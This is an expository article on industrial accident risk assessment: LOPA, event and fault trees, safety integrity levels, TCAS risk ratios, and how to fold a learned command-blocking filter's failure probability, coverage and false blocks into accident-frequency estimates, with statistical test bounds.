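# Combining the reliability of a learned safety component with other safeguards in accident risk assessment

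## How accident frequency is estimated when there are several safeguards

An accident risk assessment is an estimate of how often a hazardous installation will do serious harm, and how bad the harm will be. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors usually have several safeguards. A safeguard is anything that can stop a fault from becoming an accident, such as a relief valve, a shutdown program, an operator who answers an alarm, or a containment wall. In some installations, one of them is now a *learned safeguard*, whose decisions come from a trained model. An example would be a filter that inspects an automatic controller's commands and blocks the dangerous ones. Engineers can test how often such a filter misses a dangerous command, but to estimate accidents per year they need a calculation that includes the other safeguards. The process industries (chemicals, oil, gas) have had one since the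 1990s.

### From initiating event to accident

The calculation begins with an *initiating event*, the fault or action that starts an accident, such as a pump stopping or someone opening the wrong valve. Analysts estimate how many times per year it occurs. A *scenario* consists of one initiating event, the safeguards that can keep it from causing harm, and the harm that follows if they all fail. A *demand* is an occasion on which a safeguard must act to prevent harm, and the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the share of demands on which the safeguard fails to act as required.

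*Concepts and Requirements*, Vatn's summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, works through a case with a single safeguard, a fire pump. Fire breaks out once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The pump fails to start in 2% of fires. It must then run for three hours to put the fire out, and at 0.01 failures an hour, there is a further 3% chance that it stops too early. The pump therefore fails in about 5% of fires, and a fire burns unchecked 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years.

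The 2% in this example mostly reflects hidden faults. A standby pump can break without anyone noticing until the next test or the next fire. Engineers therefore take the probability that the pump is broken at a given moment and average it over the interval between tests. That average equals the share of demands on which the pump fails, as long as fires start at times unrelated to the pump's condition.

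When there are several safeguards, the accident happens only if every one of them fails on the same demand. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, the probabilities multiply:

accident frequency of a scenario = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of the first safeguard × PFD of the second × …

This product is the core of *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), named for the process engineers' term for safeguards, "protection layers". According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), several companies had already published their experience with the method by the time participants at a 1997 conference and workshop agreed that it needed a book, which came out in 2001. LOPA is deliberately rough, and in its simplest form analysts round every factor to a power of ten in the pessimistic direction.

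The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote out the procedure in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), after vapour from an overfilled petrol tank exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005. Stripped of what applies only to petrol tanks, it runs as follows:

1. Choose the harm to assess and its severity, for example several deaths from an explosion.
2. Find every initiating event that could lead to that harm and estimate its frequency. For a device this is its rate of dangerous failures. For a human task it is the number of times a year that someone does the task, times the probability of an error.
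3. For each initiating event, list the safeguards that act on it and multiply its frequency by their PFDs.
4. Add up the results.
5. Compare the sum with a tolerable frequency. If the sum is too high, work out what further safeguard would bring it down.

In symbols, with *i* numbering the scenarios and *j* the safeguards within each,

$$f_{\text{accident}} = \sum_i f_i \prod_j \mathrm{PFD}_{ij}$$

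The PFD has both subscripts because a safeguard that works well against one initiating event may do nothing against another. The full formula in the Leadership Group's guidance includes two more kinds of factor. One is the probability that the plant is in a state where the fault matters (a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it). The other is the probability that circumstances outside the safeguards allow the harm, such as a spark that ignites the vapour. Leaving both out means setting them to 1, which is a cautious assumption.

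Step 2 is easy to underrate. An omitted scenario adds nothing to the estimated accident frequency, however poor its safeguards are. A review of a sample of layer of protection analyses (LOPAs), commissioned by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found incomplete lists of initiating events, so the analyses may have understated how often the safeguards would have to act.

The tolerable frequency in step 5 depends on the harm. In the Leadership Group's matrix for a single scenario, an accident that would kill between two and ten people is "broadly acceptable" at less than once in a million years. If the frequency is between that and once in ten thousand years, the operator may accept the risk only after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. When there is only one initiating event, dividing the target frequency by the estimated frequency gives the PFD that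 an additional safeguard needs. For example, to reduce the frequency from 0.001 a year to 0.0001, the safeguard may fail on one demand in ten.

### Which safeguards count

AIChE's *LOPA* gives the usual conditions for including a safeguard's failure probability in the product: the safeguard must be effective, independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards' components, and auditable.

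An effective safeguard prevents the harm by itself when it works as designed. The Leadership Group breaks this into detecting the danger, determining what to do, and doing it in time. A high-level alarm on a tank only detects the danger. A complete safeguard also needs an operator who knows how to respond and a valve or pump that the operator can shut off. Timing is a particular problem for gas detectors, since detecting an overflow is of little use if the vapour reaches a flame before anyone can close the valve.

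Analysts can multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards only if the safeguards are independent of each other and of the event that starts the accident. If a failed pressure gauge starts the accident, an alarm that takes its signal from the same gauge will stay silent, and counting it would credit the plant with protection it lacks. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a 2018 note from the process safety consultancy Primatech, gives two other examples: an operator who is supposed to stop a scenario that their own mistake started, and a safeguard that runs on the utility whose loss is the initiating event. A safeguard can therefore count in one scenario but not in another. Where two safeguards depend on each other, Primatech would credit only one of them, either the one with the higher probability of failure on demand, to be conservative, or the one that receives the first demand.

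There is some disagreement about how independent safeguards must be. In the simplest LOPA, a single shared sensor, valve or person disqualifies a safeguard. A more detailed analysis may accept "sufficient" independence, but the analyst must then go through the ways each part can fail and show that the overlap is small. The British regulator's laboratory (HSL, 2016) presents the rules as a guard against dependent failures, which is a fair explanation of why they are so blunt. The rules remove the dependencies that an analyst can see, but less visible shared causes, the subject of *common-cause failure*, need separate treatment.

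Auditability means that someone can check repeatedly that the safeguard performs as claimed. Without repeated checks, its PFD in later years is a guess. Checking requires periodic functional tests for a level sensor, and exercises and records for a human response. The Leadership Group also wants some equivalent of the functional test for human responses.

### An example plant

This example uses an invented plant and round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. An optimising controller adjusts the feed and heating of a pressurised reactor to maximise output. If the pressure rises too high, an alarm sounds and an operator has to lower it. The operator's response has a PFD of 0.1. If the operator fails to do so, an automatic trip with its own pressure sensor shuts the reactor down. The trip has a PFD of 0.01.

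The figure for the operator is conventional. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, lists 0.1 as the typical PFD of operator response to alarms. The Leadership Group's guidance allows no PFD below 0.1 for an alarm that comes through the plant's ordinary control system. The response to such an alarm is rarely fully independent because, as Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, operators often need that same control system both to see the problem and to act on it. The example assumes that the operator can do both without the optimising controller.

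Three initiating events can lead to an accident. In Scenario A, the controller issues a hazardous command once a year. In Scenario B, the reactor loses its cooling water 0.1 times a year. In Scenario C, a pressure sensor reads too low 0.05 times a year. The controller then raises the real pressure, and the alarm never sounds because it uses the same sensor.

| Scenario | Initiating events per year | PFD of alarm response | PFD of trip | Accidents per year |
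| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: hazardous command | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| B: loss of cooling water | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| C: pressure sensor reads low | 0.05 | not counted | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | | | 0.0016 |

The total of 0.0016 accidents per year is an average of one accident every 625 years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the accident would harm people, which the example does not specify.

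Scenario C is the rarest of the three initiating events. It occurs half as often as the loss of cooling water but leads to five times as many accidents, because it also disables one of the two safeguards. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor would multiply by 0.1 once more and estimate Scenario C's accident frequency at 0.00005, a tenth of the correct figure.

### Event trees and fault trees

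LOPA gives only the frequency of the worst outcome in each scenario, while an *event tree* also gives the frequencies of the other outcomes. The tree starts from one event and branches at each safeguard into success and failure. The frequency of an outcome is the frequency of the starting event multiplied by the probabilities along the outcome's path. In Scenario A, the operator deals with 0.9 hazardous commands a year. Of the remaining 0.1, the trip stops 0.099, causing an unplanned shutdown about once in ten years, and 0.001 end in an accident. Event trees grow quickly as safeguards are added. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) analyses a road tunnel in which ten subsystems that each either work or fail give 1,024 possible states. The paper also lists independence as a condition of event tree analysis. An analyst can account for dependence by writing on each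 branch the probability that the safeguard fails given everything that has already failed on the path, but this requires knowing those conditional probabilities.

A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, starting from the accident. The analyst identifies what would have to be true for the accident to happen, then does the same for each cause, joining causes with AND where all are necessary and with OR where one is enough. For the example plant, an accident requires an initiating event AND a failed alarm response AND a failed trip. The alarm response fails if the operator does not react OR if the pressure sensor reads low. The faulty sensor therefore appears twice, once as an initiating event and once as a reason for the silent alarm. The tree's logic treats this as one event, which gives 0.05 × 0.01 for Scenario C without any special rule. This is why Jahanian recommends fault trees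 wherever the analyst cannot disregard dependencies between safeguards. Fault trees require specialised tools and people who know how to use them, and they account only for the shared causes that the analyst has identified.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers often give the reliability of an automatic safety function as a *safety integrity level* (SIL) instead of a PFD. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels, each a factor of ten wide:

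| Level | PFD |
| --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 up to, but not including, 0.0001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 up to, but not including, 0.001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 up to, but not including, 0.01 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 up to, but not including, 0.1 |

The trip in the example has a PFD of exactly 0.01, which is just inside SIL 1. A PFD of 0.1 falls outside every SIL band. Lundteigen notes that plants with several layers of protection often need only SIL 1 and 2, while railway signalling, which has sole responsibility for critical operations, has to reach SIL 4.

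To qualify for a SIL, a device must have a PFD in the right band and also meet the standard's requirements for the design process, which address faults that are built in from the start and cannot be fixed by replacing a part. A measured PFD of 0.01 therefore does not by itself make a learned filter a SIL 1 device. These requirements are being revised. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of IEC 61508, and the draft text at BSI, the British standards body, allows one class of AI software only with additional requirements from a separate specification.

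### Waiting for a demand, or acting all the time

A PFD makes sense only for a safeguard that responds when something goes wrong. *Concepts and Requirements* distinguishes two modes. A safety function in *demand mode* is passive during normal operation, and a fault in it can remain for months without consequence. A function in *continuous mode* helps control the plant, so a dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event almost at once. Train signalling is one of Lundteigen's examples. Because a continuous-mode function does not wait for a demand, engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead of a PFD.

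IEC 61508 further divides demand mode at one demand a year, a boundary that Lundteigen suspects is somewhat pragmatic. Above that rate, the standard again uses failures per hour, because the next demand will probably arrive before anyone has repaired a fault.

A learned filter belongs in demand mode, even though it examines every command, perhaps thousands a day. A filter that would let a dangerous command through does no harm until the controller issues one, so only the hazardous commands count as demands. The optimising controller, by contrast, acts continuously, and its failures are already in the table as the initiating event of Scenario A.

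Some filters face dangerous inputs many times a day, which formally puts them in high-demand mode, where reliability is usually measured in failures per hour. That measure fits a part that breaks and stays broken, but a filter that misses one input may well catch the next, so multiplying demand frequency by PFD remains the more natural calculation. A filter can also do harm by blocking a command that the reactor needs, much as an airbag that goes off in normal driving can cause a crash. An analyst would count this as another initiating event, which the example leaves out.

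The owner of the example plant now plans to add a learned filter with a PFD of 0.01, which will check each command the controller sends to the reactor.

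## Why one reliability factor cannot be applied to the total accident frequency

Multiplying the plant's total accident frequency by the filter's PFD gives a result that is too low by a factor of 38, even if both numbers are exactly right. The calculation is 0.0016 × 0.01 = 0.000016 accidents a year, or one in 62,500 years. This is the quickest way to include the filter, since it needs only two numbers, and it looks like the multiplication that LOPA uses for the alarm and the trip.

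The filter's reliability factor of 0.01 applies only to the controller's hazardous commands. The total accident frequency of 0.0016 also includes accidents that begin with a loss of cooling water or a false pressure reading, and the filter's success with hazardous commands does not make those accidents less frequent.

### The filter in each scenario

In Scenario A, every hazardous command has to pass through the filter, so the filter's PFD belongs in the product: 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year. In Scenario B, the cooling water stops without any command causing it, and blocking commands cannot restore it, so the filter's PFD does not belong in that scenario's product.

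Scenario C is less obvious because the controller's commands do cause the accident, and the filter examines each of them. But the filter has no pressure measurement of its own, so given the false reading, a command to add heat looks ordinary and the filter lets it through.

| Scenario | Accidents per year without the filter | Factor for the filter | Accidents per year with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
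| A: hazardous command | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| B: loss of cooling water | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| C: pressure sensor reads low | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.0016 | | 0.00061 |

The filter cuts the accident frequency in Scenario A by 99% and the total by 62%. Even a perfect filter would leave 0.0006 accidents a year, so improving the filter would reduce the total by almost nothing. Giving the alarm a separate pressure sensor would reduce it far more, because the operator could then respond in Scenario C as well. That would lower the frequency in Scenario C to 0.00005 accidents a year and the total to 0.00016.

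*Coverage* is the share of a scenario's demands on which a safeguard can act. The filter's coverage is 1 in Scenario A and 0 in the other two. In practice, coverage is often between 0 and 1, and even a small gap can greatly increase the share of demands that a reliable safeguard fails to stop. Suppose that one hazardous command in twenty reached the reactor by a route that bypasses the filter, such as a maintenance mode. The filter would then fail to stop 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 of the hazardous commands, about six times its PFD of 0.01, and it would never have examined most of the commands it failed to stop.

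### Accidents that the filter causes

The figures so far leave out the times when the filter wrongly blocks a command. In Scenario D, the filter blocks a cooling command that the reactor needs 0.2 times a year. The pressure then rises, and only the alarm and the trip remain as safeguards. This scenario adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 accidents a year, which brings the total to 0.00081.

Multiplying the total accident frequency by one reliability factor cannot account for Scenario D, where the filter causes accidents by wrongly blocking commands, because a factor below 1 can only lower the frequency. These wrong blocks now cause twenty times as many accidents as the hazardous commands the filter misses. This affects how the owner should tune the filter, because a stricter setting usually means fewer misses but more wrong blocks. If it halved the misses and increased wrong blocks by a tenth,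 accidents would fall by 0.000005 a year in Scenario A and rise by 0.00002 a year in Scenario D. If the filter blocked a needed cooling command once a year, the plant would be slightly worse off than with no filter.

### The general formula

To add a new safeguard to the sum over scenarios, an analyst needs three quantities besides those already in it. Coverage in scenario *i* is $c_i$, and $p_i$ is the new safeguard's PFD on the demands it covers there. The number of times a year that the safeguard itself starts an accident scenario *k* is $g_k$. Then

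$$f_{\text{new}} = \sum_i f_i\,\bigl[1 - c_i(1-p_i)\bigr]\prod_j \mathrm{PFD}_{ij} \;+\; \sum_k g_k \prod_j \mathrm{PFD}_{kj}$$

The bracket is the fraction of initiating events that get past the new safeguard. It equals $p_i$ with full coverage and 1 with no coverage. The products run over the other safeguards and are still valid only if all the failures are independent, which is doubtful when the same difficult situations can defeat several safeguards.

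Dividing the new total by the old one gives a single factor, which for the example plant is 0.00081 / 0.0016, or about 0.51. This is a valid summary of what the filter does for that plant, but it comes from the calculation by scenario, cannot replace it, and applies only to that plant's mixture of initiating events. Suppose a sister plant has the same equipment but loses its cooling water once a year instead of once in ten years. It has 0.0025 accidents a year without the filter and 0.00171 with it, so its factor is 0.68. An analyst who used 0.51 for this plant would estimate about 0.0013 accidents a year with the filter instead of 0.00171. The filter is equally good in both plants, but its factor differs because a larger share of the sister plant's accidents start where it cannot act.

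A total can also combine accidents of different severity. All four scenarios in the example end in the same accident, but in another system a filter might prevent many small releases and none of the large explosions. One of the two comparisons that Jahanian offers accounts for this by dividing the range of possible harm into segments and checking the frequency in each segment against its own tolerable limit.

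### Figures that look like a PFD

The formula also fails if $p_i$ is not a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The error rate per decision is the easiest figure to mistake for a PFD. Suppose the controller sends 1,000 commands a day, or 365,000 a year, and one of those 365,000 is hazardous. A filter that approved every command would make one error in 365,000 decisions and be more than 99.999% accurate, but its PFD would be 1 because it would approve the only command it needed to block.

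*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates a learned classifier's probability of misclassification per random input, weighting inputs by how often the classifier will encounter them in operation. This is a reasonable measure for a classifier in continuous use, but for a filter it averages over many harmless commands. Calculating the PFD requires the error rate on hazardous commands, and estimating that takes different test data.

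Dong and colleagues first identify the hazards of the whole system through a systematic review known as a hazard and operability study. They then use a fault tree to break the system's safety target down into requirements for particular functions of the learned component. They therefore apply the component's error rate at the points where an error can contribute to an accident, rather than multiplying the total accident frequency by it.

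Failure rates per hour cause a different problem, because they have units. The filter receives one hazardous command a year and misses it with probability 0.01, so its failure rate is 0.01 a year, or about 0.0000011 an hour. Anyone who mistook this hourly rate for a probability and multiplied the plant's accident frequency of 0.0016 a year by it would expect one accident in about 550 million years. An analyst who knows the demand rate can convert between the two measures, because the failure rate equals the PFD times the demand rate. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) uses this conversion to apply a model of continuously running software to systems that act on demand.

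Bishop's main example shows how far a software failure rate can be from an accident frequency. Realistic testing can show that a piece of software has no more than about 0.0001 failures an hour. With 100 critical systems on each airliner and 50 million flight hours a year, that would allow 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number was around 40, from all causes. The gap exists partly because the test result is only an upper bound, and partly because backup systems and pilots prevent most dangerous software failures from ending in a crash. Bishop therefore multiplies the failure rate by the probability that a failure leads to an accident, and he suggests that such safeguards can justify a value of about 0.001 for that probability. Using a single factor is legitimate here because it applies to a single kind of initiating event.

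Two figures called PFD may measure different things. A standby pump's PFD mostly reflects hidden faults, while a program's can be a constant probability of giving a wrong answer on demand. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* examines this difference and concludes that the two will generally not be equal. More frequent testing lowers a pump's PFD because faults are found sooner, but it does not improve a filter that consistently misjudges a certain command unless someone uses the test results to retrain it.

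A learned filter can fail because its computer is down or because it misses a hazardous command while running. If the computer were down 0.5% of the time, with commands going through unchecked, and the filter missed 1% of hazardous commands while running, it would fail on 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.5%, of hazardous commands. In the general formula, this downtime is a loss of coverage.

### Aviation's risk ratio

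In one field, aircraft collision avoidance, engineers do use a single factor for a safeguard, and they have good reasons. Airliners carry the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When a collision threatens, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which is an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the last of three layers, after the design of airspace and flight plans and after air traffic control. TCAS uses fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the method of assessing it would suit a learned safeguard equally well.

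The factor is the *risk ratio*:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision} \mid \text{encounter, with TCAS})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision} \mid \text{encounter, without TCAS})}$$

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, measured the ratio in simulation. They drew 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of encounters between aircraft in American airspace, based on nine months of radar data and more than 24 million flight hours. They then ran these encounters with different equipment and pilot behaviour. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision.

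With version 7.1 on both aircraft and both crews following their advisories, the risk ratio was 1.59%. Of this, 1.28 percentage points are near collisions that happen with or without TCAS, and 0.31 points are near collisions that happen only because a TCAS advisory sends an aircraft into a conflict it would otherwise have avoided. These two parts correspond to the two sums in the general formula. Using the risk ratio therefore avoids both errors that made the shortcut fail for the example plant, because the ratio includes encounters that the system cannot resolve as well as the harm that the system causes.

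It can do this because Espindle and colleagues measured the overall outcome, with and without the system, over the same set of encounters. The set already contains the scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, so nobody has to list them and estimate coverage for each. For a safeguard that faces a well-recorded population of similar events, this is arguably better than a calculation by scenario, which depends on an analyst having thought of every scenario.

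An analyst may multiply an accident frequency by a risk ratio under a few conditions:

- The frequency must come from operation without the safeguard.
- The mixture of dangerous situations must match the one in which someone measured the ratio, and so must the behaviour of the people who act on the safeguard's output.
- The safeguard must not change how often dangerous situations arise, for instance by making controllers or pilots less careful.

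The ratio must also measure the same kind of event as the frequency it is applied to. The simulations count near collisions, so applying the ratio to actual collisions assumes that TCAS reduces both in the same proportion.

### When the factor stops transferring

The condition about the starting frequency is easy to violate because recorded accidents are often the best data available. Katz and colleagues report that jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate that has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970. Airlines have used TCAS widely since the mid-1990s, so this rate already reflects any collisions it has prevented. Multiplying the rate by 1.59% would give one collision per 41 billion flight hours and would count the benefit of TCAS twice.

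The same applies when a new version replaces an old one. When both crews responded, the risk ratio was 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1. The upgrade thus removes about 1% of the remaining near collisions in those encounters, and an analyst who starts from a record made with version 7.0 should reduce the recorded frequency by only that 1%. The plant owner will have a similar problem in a few years, when the plant's records come from operation with the filter.

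The other conditions are harder to check. Espindle and colleagues compared their results with earlier simulations that used a model of European encounters. Those simulations included only one of the two changes that make up version 7.1, but the system was otherwise the same.

| Situation | Risk ratio, American encounters | Risk ratio, European encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
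| Both have TCAS, one crew ignores its advisory | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

In the American column, the ratio rises sixfold when one crew ignores its advisory. Much of the increase comes from near collisions that TCAS causes, whose contribution grows from 0.31 to 4.27 percentage points. Crews do not always respond to advisories. If one crew ignored its advisory in a tenth of encounters, and these were no more dangerous than the rest, the ratio would be about 2.4%, roughly 50% higher than if both crews always responded.

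The same equipment performs worse in Europe, by a factor of about two in the last two rows of the table. This is partly because TCAS has to estimate where the other aircraft is heading vertically, and sudden climbs and descents make that estimate less accurate. In the American model, 60% to 75% of aircraft fly level during an encounter, depending on altitude, compared with 35% to 55% in the European model.

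An analyst cannot correct for this by reweighting the American encounters. Against aircraft without TCAS, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 10.81% in American encounters where the other aircraft flew level and 16.10% where it did not. Even if the other aircraft never flew level, the ratio would be only about 16%, but the European figure for that version is 23.1%, so something else must also differ. Espindle and colleagues mention air traffic control procedures, the share of traffic near airports and the way each team built its model. Unless the analyst knows how much each of these contributes, the only safe course is to measure the ratio again with local encounters.

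An airspace with a lower risk ratio can still have more near collisions if its aircraft have encounters more often. American aircraft had an encounter every 61 flight hours and European aircraft every 432. With version 7.1 and both crews responding, there are about 8 near collisions per 10 million flight hours in the American model and 1.3 in the European one, even though the European risk ratio is higher.

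Finally, the American model includes only encounters between two aircraft that TCAS should be able to resolve. Its risk ratio does not apply to other encounters, some of which are very dangerous. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on board both aircraft died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The airliner carried TCAS version 7.0. Its height just before the impact was 313 feet, according to the NTSB's investigation report (2026).

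TCAS issues no resolution advisories at that height. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explained to the board that the system withholds them below 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. The crew received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision, but pilots are told not to manoeuvre on an alert alone. In Wagner's words, TCAS "worked as designed". Its coverage for resolution advisories was zero, so the right factor for this encounter was 1, whatever the risk ratio at higher altitudes.

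The designers chose these limits to reduce nuisance alerts. In simulations with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS on airliners, lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%, though only the coverage changed. How much of that gain would remain in daily use depends partly on the crews, since nuisance alerts can distract pilots and weaken their trust in the system, as Katz and colleagues note. Users also cannot plan around a coverage limit they do not know. When NTSB investigators (2026) asked five of the airline's pilots about the altitude limits, only one could correctly state the limit that applied in the accident.

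## Estimating how often a learned safeguard fails when it is needed

The calculations so far have assumed that the filter's PFD is 0.01. To estimate this figure, the plant owner has to test the filter on hazardous commands and count how many it misses. Counting the misses is much easier than choosing the right commands and knowing which later situations the result still applies to.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

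Unlike a pump, which may start today and fail to start tomorrow, a program with no random element always gives the same output for the same input. If it misjudges a certain command once, it will misjudge that command every time. Such a program may therefore seem to have only faults, not a failure probability.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find the randomness in the demands instead. For each possible input $d$, the program's answer is either right or wrong, and that never changes. Chance decides which input arrives next. If $Q(d)$ is the probability that the next demand is $d$, and $w(d)$ is 1 where the program answers wrongly and 0 where it answers correctly, then

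$$\mathrm{PFD} = \sum_d Q(d)\,w(d)$$

The distribution $Q$ is the *demand profile*, and the PFD is the share of it that falls on inputs the program gets wrong. The sum has to include both the inputs the program's designers expected and the corrupted data that faults elsewhere in the system might pass to it.

In the example plant, suppose that nine out of ten hazardous commands add too much heat, and that the filter blocks all of these. The rest open the feed valve too far, and the filter misses one in ten of those. Its PFD is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the plant switched to a product for which half of the hazardous commands opened the feed valve too far, the PFD would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The filter would then be five times as likely to fail on demand, even though the program had not changed. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in the inputs *distribution shift*.

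A large language model that picks its words partly at random can judge the same input differently on two occasions. In that case $w(d)$ is a probability between 0 and 1, but the formula is otherwise the same.

### What counts as a failure

A learned safeguard fails most obviously when it misses a hazard, such as when the filter approves a command it should block. It also fails if its answer comes too late, for instance after the feed valve has opened. And it can fail to give a usable answer because its computer has crashed or the model has returned something the surrounding software cannot read.

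Whether a missing answer from the filter is dangerous depends on the design. If every command waits for approval, a crashed filter blocks hazardous commands, but it also blocks commands that the reactor needs, as in Scenario D. If commands go through by default, every missing answer to a hazardous command is a failure on demand.

As Ladkin and Littlewood point out, software almost never performs a whole safety function, because it calculates values that some device has to act on. A test that feeds commands to the model and records its outputs therefore measures only part of the filter. The PFD in the accident calculation must also include failures of the device that stops a blocked command.

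### How many test demands a PFD needs

If the filter's true PFD is $p$, it handles one random demand correctly with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent demands with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose it has just handled $n$ demands without a failure. To see which values of $p$ this result makes implausible, set the probability of a clean run to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

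If a filter handles $n$ demands without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about $3/n$. A filter with a higher PFD would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. At this confidence level, 300 demands without a failure support a PFD of no more than 0.01, and 30,000 support one of no more than 0.0001. For 99% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood give figures of 460 and 46,000 demands.

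If the filter fails once, the same reasoning applies to the probability of at most one failure, $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1}$, and the bound rises to about $4.74/n$.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound on PFD | Bound after 300 demands | Demands needed to support 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.010 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.016 | 474 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.021 | 630 |

If the safeguard fails once in 300 demands, the test no longer rules out a PFD of 0.01 with 95% confidence. The observed failure rate is only 0.0033, so this failure does not show that the PFD is above 0.01.

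The rule can reject good filters. A filter with a true PFD of 0.01 would get through 300 demands without a failure only 5% of the time, and one with a PFD of 0.001 would still fail at least once in 26% of such tests. To be fairly sure of passing, a filter must have a true PFD much lower than the one the test is meant to support, or the test must be long enough to allow for a few failures.

The owner should choose the stopping rule before the test begins. If the owner plans 300 demands and decides to extend the test to 474 only after seeing one failure, the confidence is no longer 95%. A filter with a PFD of 0.01 has a 4.9% chance of completing the first 300 demands without a failure. It has a further 2.6% chance of failing once in those 300 and then completing the next 174 without a failure, so it would pass about 7.5% of the time.

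The controller issues one hazardous command a year, so collecting 300 real demands would take 300 years. The owner has to construct them instead, probably in a simulator, where running 30,000 may take little more effort than running 300. This makes a very low bound easy to obtain, but the bound applies to simulated demands and not necessarily to real ones.

### The conditions behind the rule

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly to argue against developers who "put in the numbers". In one of their examples, a client wants to use an operating system in a function that must reach SIL 3, and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, far more than the arithmetic requires. But the operating system's behaviour can depend on everything it has received since it started, including the timing. The whole sequence from start-up to shutdown is therefore a single input, and hardly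 any such sequence occurs twice. The client would have to show that the new application will produce the same sequences, with the same frequencies, as the old applications did, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could do that.

For a learned filter, the equivalent requirement is that the test commands follow the real demand profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, and use an example to show why similarity isn't enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, but the operating records don't contain that combination because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If a new application occasionally produces the combination, the software will fail each time, however good its record.

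Leaving a kind of demand out of the test matters most when the measured probability of failure on demand (PFD) is low. If that kind makes up a share δ of real demands, and the program fails on all of them, the true PFD can exceed the measured value by up to δ. With δ at 0.1%, a PFD of 0.1 hardly changes, but a PFD of 0.0001 could become about eleven times as large. Long tests with simulated commands can therefore produce a more precise estimate than the owner's knowledge of the demand profile justifies.

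Engineers usually know little about the demands a learned filter will face. Its test commands come from past incidents and from engineers' ideas about what might go wrong, and its training data probably came from the same sources. Engineers can read a conventional program's rules to work out how it will handle an unfamiliar input, but they generally have to run a trained model to find out. When people try to get past a safeguard, they choose the demands themselves, so there is no fixed demand profile.

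Software can also depend on conditions that nobody thinks of as inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Learned models are particularly prone to such hidden dependencies, because they can learn to rely on any feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data.

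The rule also requires independent demands, so running a deterministic filter twice on the same command counts as one demand. Developers often build a large test set by varying a few examples, say by writing ten versions of each of 30 hazardous commands. If the filter always treats the versions of a command alike, the 300 tests count as only 30 demands, and the bound is 0.1 rather than 0.01.

Memory can also make demands dependent. Ladkin and Littlewood show that some programs with memory still fit the rule. For example, a function that shuts down a process when the temperature rises too fast has to store earlier readings, but an analyst can treat the whole series as one input if the program returns to the same starting state afterwards. A filter that reads the last hour of commands would also fit, with each hour-long history counting as one demand. A language model that keeps adding to its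 own notes never returns to its starting state, so one early mistake may affect all its later decisions.

The safeguard must also stay the same. Retraining the filter produces a different program, and a new alarm threshold, a reworded instruction to a language model or an update by the company that hosts it may do so too. Each version needs its own test. An owner who retrained the filter every month would need 3,600 clean demands a year to support a PFD of 0.01 for every version. The demands would also have to be new, because a filter retrained on the commands it missed will probably catch them next time, which is little evidence of how it handles commands it has not seen.

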